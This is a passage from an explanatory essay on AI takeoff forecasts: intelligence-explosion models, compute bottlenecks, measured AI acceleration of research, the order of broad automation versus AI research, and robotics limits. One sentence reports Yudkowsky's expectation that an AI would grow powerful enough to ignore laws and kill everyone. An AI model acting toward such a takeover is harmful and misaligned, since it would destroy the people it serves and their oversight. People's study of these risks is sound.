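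Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged over the three areas and used 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

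The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. The value of *r* is uncertain, and its 90% range extends below 1 for two of the three research areas. The estimate for λ is also odd, because economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover. Some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case *r* is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make it higher. Forethought's central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so it treats acceleration as about as likely as not.

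Another problem with the equation is that it treats improvement as continuous, and when *r* is above 1 its curve reaches infinity on a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord showed what happens if AI improves in separate rounds instead. Suppose the first round takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a month, at most 48 rounds fit into those four years, and AI can't reach infinity however much it gains in each.

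Progress in Ord's version can still be faster than exponential, so this is not an argument against a takeoff lasting a few months. But his version does make the length of each round important, because an AI that can improve itself by fine-tuning in a few days can go through many more rounds in a year than one that needs a three-month training run.

Ord also notes that these models usually measure efficiency. They describe a company running more and more AI researchers of the same ability, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Superintelligence requires better researchers as well as more of them, and the equation can account for better researchers only if we know how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

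### Do the experiments run out?

A company that automated research would have plenty of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that a day of research work takes about 500,000. If expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than current models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, but they would all need chips for their experiments.

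In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can replace missing experiments with more careful design and better choices. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, however many researchers there are. A software intelligence explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. But in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

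"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Its basic calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily replace computing power. An alternative calculation gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

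The calculations disagree because they count either computation or experiments close to the scale of the leading models. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which makes it look as if they were replacing people with computation. But the leading models were also growing, so each experiment close to their scale needed more computation, and its price rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as people usually do when something they can't do without gets more expensive.

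How much a shortage of compute would limit AI research depends on whether researchers need experiments close to the scale of the best models. If they can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would take. A fixed advantage like this would let research progress further before compute limits it, but the limit would remain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

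Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle this. They had 27 observations and had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Chan and colleagues reviewed the question a year later and still found the evidence mixed. Researchers can predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but nobody knows how many other discoveries made on small models also hold for large ones.

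Chan and colleagues also considered other obstacles. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. For coding and mathematics, companies get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research offers some of the same quick feedback, but biology offers much less. Chan and colleagues found little evidence on which research tasks will resist automation, or on how much long training runs will slow progress. Overall, they judged that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably getting close.

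### What AI contributes today

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from 1% in March according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The estimate measures how much of the work AI does, which can rise a great deal before research goes much faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours they work themselves, a figure with the same limitation.

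METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence about speed. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before at well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

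The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. They fall to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Most of the benchmark tasks had clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

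In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra considers what would happen if faster research kept producing AI that made research faster still. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of speed doesn't show that more will follow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier jump, in April 2024, when AI capabilities began improving nearly twice as fast. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the jump may have come from a new training method, with little help from AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier jump.

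People also disagree about how much more productive researchers must become before overall progress doubles. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to work about 5 times as fast, and reads AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8 times. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, or about 40 times. METR's finding fits the lower figures better. If those figures are right, AI can double the pace of progress long before it can do the whole job of AI research.

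AI does less well where it has no score to improve. It can raise a benchmark score by trying one change after another and keeping whatever helps, but it can't choose a research question or recognise a dead end that way. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks sometimes doesn't make real work more productive. They add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models some of its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

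Yet even GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could do a large piece of AI development when people chose the goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the model handled the later stages of another model's training after receiving fairly vague instructions. This looks like the uneven progress that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, with coding and engineering ahead of research taste. Such progress supports putting AI research early in the order. It is much less clear how long AI will take to acquire research taste. If it takes many years, robots and factories will have time to advance.

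### Superintelligence without a factory

All four milestones in the takeoff forecast are cognitive, so an AI could reach the last one even if no robot could repair a pump. The 2,000-fold speed-up at that point applies only to software research, not to physical work such as pouring concrete or opening a copper mine.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed no increase in computing power for training, so their forecast needs no new chip factories before April 2028. They argue that better software is enough. They leave out robots, mines and power plants because they can answer their question without them. The AI Futures Project's newer model includes growth in the supply of chips, but only as a projection.

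The forecast therefore can't be evidence that mass production of robots follows soon after superintelligence, which requires a separate argument about industry. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up progress in other technologies. Scientists would still need time for physical experiments, and companies would have to set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

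## Could the wider economy be automated before AI research is?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can replace AI researchers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described faster research as the main benefit of AI or one of the main ones.

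### Where growth comes from

Erdil and Barnett start with American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that growth came from giving workers more machines and buildings. Private and public research and development together contributed about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth of the total. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

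Erdil and Barnett then compare what AI labour would add in research with what it would add across the economy. In the United States, 1% more labour of all kinds raises output by about 0.6%, which is probably around five times the effect of 1% more research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. Whoever owns an AI that can do both will therefore mostly sell it for ordinary work, especially since much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. The larger economy can then build more machines and run more AI, so growth accelerates, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion".

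The argument so far is about value, which doesn't settle what AI will automate first. Shop workers earn far more in total than AI researchers do, but AI may still learn to do AI research first. Erdil and Barnett need two more claims to show that the wider economy would be automated before AI research.

One argument is that automating AI research alone wouldn't achieve much, because researchers need chips to run experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If thinking and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's later attempt to estimate it produced two incompatible answers.

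The other claim is that research is harder to automate than it looks. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of them, and for one of the five most important. Tasks that needed more than reasoning included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that an AI that could do all of this could already do a great many routine jobs.

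The medical example is a good argument about medicine, but it doesn't show that AI research will be automated later than most of the economy, because AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples. AI research does require long projects and a good deal of judgement, so it may well be automated later than much office work.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives further reasons to expect AI research to come early, even among jobs that people do entirely on computers:

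- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would pay even if the first capable AIs were expensive to run.
- A researcher with one brilliant idea and many bad ones is still valuable, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable.
- Few laws require a human to do AI research.

The reply also points out that governments care about power as well as output. Automating research on chips, weapons and AI could strengthen a country more than automating its shops, even if automating the shops added more to its economy. The reply still treats Epoch AI's view as a serious possibility, and says only that AI research is "more likely than not" to be automated first.

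People who expect the wider economy to be automated first can still expect AI to have large effects. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think an intelligence explosion is implausible. But they expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, according to the listing for their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil estimated that AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does was about 30 years away. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years shorter, according to the transcript on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

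### How automation could pay for itself

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of this kind of growth. It works as a loop:

1. Society spends part of its output on chips and on research into better hardware and software. This increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. Some of the effective compute trains larger models, which can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
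3. The rest runs those models as "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power the task needs.
4. Human and digital workers produce more output, and society invests part of it in the next round.

*GATE* assumes that tasks are complements, so that doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The total labour input, *T*, is

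*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ)

where *T*ᵢ is the amount of work done on task *i*, and ρ is a negative number. The further ρ is below zero, the more the scarcest tasks hold back the rest.

Suppose ρ is −1 and AI provides unlimited free labour for half of all tasks. The total labour input only doubles if the people who used to do those tasks can't switch to other work, and quadruples if they all can. At 90% automation, the labour input is 10 times the original without switching and 100 times with it. At 99%, the figures are 100 and 10,000. Output rises by less, because production also needs buildings, machines and land. Most of the growth comes near the end, when people have few tasks left to do.

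*GATE* shows how broad automation could sustain itself, but it can't show that this would happen before AI research is automated. In the model, software progress depends on how much society spends on research. AI speeds this up only by making society richer, not by doing researchers' jobs, so the model excludes a software intelligence explosion of the kind Kokotajlo and Lifland describe.

The model also ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, without separating mental from physical work. In the model, AI with enough computing power can do both an accountant's job and a plumber's. This leaves out robots and most of the sequence of physical steps.

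In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell questioned whether work divides into separate tasks. He gave an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Suppose she has to write Trammell an email about a problem and then discuss it with him on a video call. AI could write the email faster, but she would then have to learn what it had written before the call. Writing the email herself is quicker overall, so AI that can do half of her job saves her no time.

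If much of work is like this, models such as *GATE* show the effects of AI arriving too early and too gradually, because little changes until AI can do the whole job, and then a lot changes at once. The eventual gains could also be larger than these models predict, because a single AI could remember and connect far more work than one person can. Trammell also saw little basis for how such models estimate the computing power each share of tasks requires.

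### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes him, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling.

Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3%, which doubles it in a little over 23 years.

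The test measures speed, but it is really about whether AI transforms the economy before the most explosive part of the takeoff or only during it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that people on both sides mostly agree that progress becomes very fast once AI reaches human level, but disagree about what the world looks like just before that. Christiano expected AI that could produce 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI that could produce 100%, because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would still be very valuable.

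Even a slow takeoff could surprise people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that is a perfect substitute for human workers and whose output triples every year. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output begins at about 1% of it. Total output then grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth, before doubling in the fifth. The economy almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, making the takeoff slow by Christiano's test. But two years in, growth still looks fairly normal. If AI output grew fivefold every year instead, the economy would grow by only about a third in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

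In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted Christiano's claim that weaker systems would come before the most powerful ones, but disputed that they would have nearly as large an effect. He gave examples of small differences with large effects. A slight change can take a nuclear reactor from producing almost no power to sustaining a chain reaction. Chimpanzees share most of our biology but have built nothing close to a spaceship. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled 10% as many transactions.

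Yudkowsky also expected laws and institutions to limit the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months, and an AI that can build houses cheaply is no use where building them is illegal. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore these obstacles and then killed everyone.

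Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select for animals that were useful to an economy, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful AI. Those companies have a strong incentive to sell whatever works now. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that guns improved gradually over centuries, while aeroplanes and nuclear weapons arrived suddenly. Aeroplanes did so partly because few people were working on them, and nuclear weapons because a chain reaction needs every part to work. AI gets enormous investment, so a sudden jump would have to come from something in the nature of intelligence. The commercially useful AI released since 2021 supports Christiano on this point, but it is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument about laws and institutions.

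Measuring output is also a problem because, as Trammell pointed out, growth in real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) weights each product by how much people spend on it. People spend little on a new invention while it is rare, and may spend little on it again once it is abundant and cheap. AI could therefore change the world a great deal while measured growth stayed fairly low for some time. Trammell doubted that this would last, but it means a takeoff could fail Christiano's test even if AI's real effects were large.

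### Davidson's position in between

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy measured takeoff from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate all of them. It weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating a task and could make the necessary changes within a year.

Davidson guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. In a simple calculation where people do all the work, effective compute roughly triples each year, so closing the gap takes about eight years. A more careful calculation, with more bottlenecks, gives about 12 years. This falls to five once AI helps with research and makes the economy richer. Davidson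 then ran the model many times with different assumptions and got a median of about three years, with an 80% range from 10 months to 12.5 years.

AI research is automated somewhat early in this model, because Davidson assumed that its tasks are easier to automate than those in the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it may already be doing most of the work in AI research. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take three years in the whole economy and five in software and hardware research, where automation starts sooner and has less help from AI at first. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive work.

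Davidson's model therefore falls between the two orders. AI becomes useful across much of the economy before it can do all of AI research, as Erdil and Barnett expect, but faster AI research is a large part of why the remaining tasks are automated so quickly. The model also leaves out the delay between AI being able to do a task and anyone using it for that task. AI might be able to do half the world's office work while most offices carried on as before. That would fit Davidson's model, but to most people it would still look as if AI research had been automated first.

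Davidson's 2023 model combined software, hardware and the wider economy in one simulation. He later worked with Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill to distinguish Forethought's three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. According to the forum reply, the loop that includes chip production is close to the growth that Erdil and Barnett expect. Davidson's later work therefore allows for the wider economy to be automated before AI research, as they expect, if the software loop fades.

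The dates in the 2023 report now look too late. Its median forecast for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, while Kokotajlo's current median for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028.

### What 2026 shows

World output is growing nowhere near 19% a year. Growth could still rise quickly, because in the example where AI output triples every year, growth is also close to normal two years before it reaches 50%. But if Kokotajlo is right about 2028, time is running short for a slow takeoff. A four-year doubling ending then would have had to start in 2024, and most of the growth would have to come in the next two years.

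In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in these records rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, a gap that was 15% a year earlier. Employers mostly made these cuts by hiring fewer young people. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where AI mostly helps people do the work themselves.

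Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version, call the diagnosis flawed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that others have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Those findings support the pattern, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause.

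By contrast, Anthropic estimates that its model led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. AI seems to have gone much further inside AI companies than in the wider economy, which favours the view that AI research will be automated first. But these are different kinds of evidence. Anthropic still employs people to supervise that work, so its payroll records wouldn't show a quarter of its research as automated either. Other companies may be going through some of the same change without it yet affecting how many people they employ.

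Revenue gives a rough idea of how much work AI is doing. Davidson estimated that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and automating 1% about $500 billion. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. AI companies earn far more now, but still a small fraction of $10 trillion. Revenue understates what AI does, because customers keep much of the benefit. Even so, general automation on the scale that Erdil and Barnett describe should eventually bring in trillions of dollars.

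### Where the predictions differ

Both orders predict better coding agents, rising revenue and more data centres, so these trends are little evidence for one order over the other. Better coding agents are especially uninformative because they help both AI companies and ordinary software firms.

| What to look for | If AI research comes first | If the wider economy comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs when an AI company no longer needs human researchers | Most people outside software still have theirs | AI has already displaced workers in many industries |
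| AI progress if the supply of chips stops growing | It keeps speeding up for a while | It slows, even with plenty of AI researchers |
| What most of the leading companies' AI does | A growing share works on better AI | Most of it does ordinary work for customers |
| Public opinion | It may change only after the fastest progress has begun | It changes earlier, as people lose their jobs |

The chip prediction is the most useful because researchers could test it before AI research or the wider economy is fully automated. An AI company could hold the computing power for its experiments constant for several months, add many AI researchers, and measure how much faster its software improves. If the speedup is small, Erdil and Barnett are right that computing power is the bottleneck, and further acceleration would require more chips. A large and lasting speedup would undermine their main reason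 for expecting automated AI research to achieve little by itself.

Employment figures will take longer to become conclusive. If AI takes over entry-level office work across many industries in 2027 while AI companies still rely on people to choose their experiments, it will look much more likely than it does now that the wider economy will be automated before AI research. If an AI company replaces its last human researcher while national employment is still close to normal, Erdil and Barnett will have been wrong about the order, but they may still be right about where most of the money comes from.

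## What stands between a capable AI and industry that runs without people?

An AI company could let its last human researcher go and still depend on millions of people who dig ore, weld pipes, drive lorries and repair power lines. Scenarios compress the replacement of these workers more often than any other step. In *AI 2027*, people become unnecessary to industry about two and a half years after Agent-5 arrives. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is more likely to happen half a century from now.

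### Six milestones

Applied to AI research and to AI production, Cotra's thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy make six milestones.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: without people, output falls but not to zero | AI agents make some progress alone, however slowly | Machines keep some chips and electricity coming with nobody at work |
| Parity: losing the AIs costs more output than losing all the people | Progress would slow more without the AIs than without the staff | Chip and power output would fall further without AI than without workers |
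| Supremacy: without people, output rises | Human researchers only slow the work down | Human workers only get in the way |

The share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without their machines, as Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence, but losing the farmers would still eliminate the entire yield.

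Cotra doubts that AI research has reached adequacy yet. She thinks progress would stop within weeks if giant teams of today's agents replaced all the humans, though she wouldn't be totally shocked if the agents could already keep going. Nobody is likely to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years of 2026, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year, or around 2031. She defines "full automation" of AI research as the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, which falls between parity and supremacy.

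Cotra reasons that AIs which had passed research supremacy could learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips, from far less data than today's models need. Reaching the three production milestones would then "mainly" require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Those two tasks include nearly all of the physical steps in the sequence.

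Her dates for production come from her January 2026 post on self-sufficient AI. She thought such AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. The AI population would have to repair everything it ran on, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build new power stations. According to Planned Obsolescence, the AIs would also have to find new raw materials when the old sources ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

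However capable an AI is, industry can't run without people until somebody installs the robots. An AI could be able to run a power station and still lose its electricity if people had never put it in charge of one. Cotra doubts that this would cause a delay of more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which is already trying to automate itself and could buy slower suppliers.

### AI gives the orders, people do the work

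An AI needs only cognitive ability to direct human workers, so it can start doing this before robots are capable. In the stage Davidson and Hadshar describe in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), manual workers carry phones or wear other sensors, and an AI watches each person work and gives advice on the spot. It also uses the recordings to improve whole factories. On a complicated project, it can track many people and change the plan as they go.

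Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, from three gains:

- Better workers, about 2 times. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and AI could bring everyone close to the best or beyond.
- Better-run firms, about 3 times. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- More workers, about 2 times. People whose office jobs have gone to AI take up manual work.

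The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the note rough and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

A gain that large is unlikely to come quickly. Twice as many manual workers need twice as many tools, and ten times the output needs far more steel and electricity, which take time to build up. The gains probably also overlap, because top firms do better partly by employing better workers. They also do better partly because they own better machines, which other firms can't get from advice.

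The gain also comes only once. Nobody can manufacture more people, so output levels off when everyone is working as well as they can. Further growth needs robots, which take over gradually while people keep the tasks they still do better than robots. Until the robots have taken over every task, AI can run production, but only with human workers.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee give forecasts for the arrival of self-sufficient AI that are decades apart. Cotra repeats that it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a median estimate of 50 years, and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving.

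Lee's scepticism comes from writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see delivery robots run by a company called Starship. The wheeled boxes carried lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of repairs, human helpers and low profits. He thinks that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

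Over her ten years, Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, as they are already trying to do, while AI in general becomes much more intelligent. The period therefore doesn't start with a finished superintelligence that has to build an industry from nothing. She also allows that AI could skip most of the robots by inventing microscopic, partly biological machines.

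### Bad bodies or bad control?

Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but they aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is that AI can't control them well enough. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once. If the main problem is the hardware, engineers have years of work ahead, however capable AI becomes.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the best case that control, rather than hardware, has limited what machines can do. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. They couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines controlled by people have built structures under the sea, performed surgery and, since the late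 1940s, handled radioactive material. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

If a skilled operator can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the control is missing. But the robots that pass this test are mostly specialised. The roboticist Benjie Holson lists the limits that operators of more general robots face, and Brooks agrees with the list in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Operators can't feel forces at the robot's wrists or anything its fingers touch, they can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and they can place things only to within one to three centimetres. Robots operated this way can fold towels but can't start a small screw.

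Binder also argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the skills to operate robots and other machinery. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, a feel for how objects move and the ability to keep learning.

How much this proves depends on what counts as a remote job. Steering an undersea robot from a ship is remote work, and if such jobs count, Binder's conclusion is true almost by definition. But AI would then have to be able to control machines before it could do every remote job, and that may happen later than forecasters expect if they are thinking of office work. If only office work counts, the conclusion needs evidence. Many excellent mechanical engineers would weld poorly until they had practised. AI would probably need practice too, though once one copy had learned to weld, all the others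 could have the skill.

### The sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks the usual kind of practice won't be enough. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, and she takes four times as long. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn another the right way round.

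A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets people tighten their grip before they drop it. When Brooks wrote in September 2025, Tesla and the robot company Figure were planning to train humanoids on videos of people at work, which don't record what those people's hands feel.

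Brooks expects that to fail because no technology exists for recording touch and keeping the parts of the signal that matter. Machine learning's earlier successes built on such technology. Speech recognition started from ways of compressing sound that telephone engineers had already worked out. Image recognition had cameras and a network design modelled on the visual system of animals, and language models had writing. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

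The match videos support both sides. Numb fingertips made an easy task slow and clumsy, but the woman did light the match. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed could still be worth having if it were cheap and worked all night, and Binder expects AI to have more than enough patience. But the woman had practised all her life with working fingertips, and she could still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles.

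Robots may also be able to use other senses. Self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with lidar and radar, and a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. MIT researchers have built a device that holds a robot hand parallel to the wearer's own and records what the robot's fingers touch while the wearer controls them. Robots can also learn from their own attempts, which requires sensors but no recordings of human touch.

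Factories could also change the work to suit the robots. Most machines have handles, knobs and screws because people have hands. Binder points out that AI programmers don't type on keyboards, and that a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is part of its arm. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after the world's machines were refitted with bigger knobs. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against robots taking over human jobs as they are now than against new factories built for robots, though somebody has to design and build those factories first.

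### What robots can do in late 2026

In July 2026 Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics 2 model on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for a ziplock bag. People find a bulb's thread largely by feel when screwing it in, so Brooks would predict the difference between the two bulb tasks. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers had a 74% success rate on general picking and placing, which fits Binder's view that simple hands can do a lot.

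Its successor came out less than four months later. Parada (2026) calls it DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. According to company results in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Even if the July success rate with light bulbs doubled, a robot would still fail with more than a quarter of them.

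The more important test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the job's progress while another controlled the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line.

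For a general-purpose robot in a real factory, 96% is impressive, but it is far too low for the factory to run without people. If that is the success rate for each bracket, and the robot handles one a minute, it makes about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and a person has to find them. A job with 20 steps, each this reliable, would succeed only 44% of the time.

AI that wasn't designed for robots can also control them. According to Binder, language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. In these systems the language model supplies the high-level control. Dexterous movement comes from training on recordings of people operating machines remotely, which has produced robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. So the evidence that general intelligence carries over to machinery is stronger for planning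 a job than for doing the handwork. Together, the 2026 results suggest that control is improving quickly but fine finger work is still behind.

### Robots that break down

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks, which assumes that it lasts that long. Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. That robot replaces about $5,000 of labour in a week, so the repair, transport and lost time must together cost less than that each week for the robot to save money.

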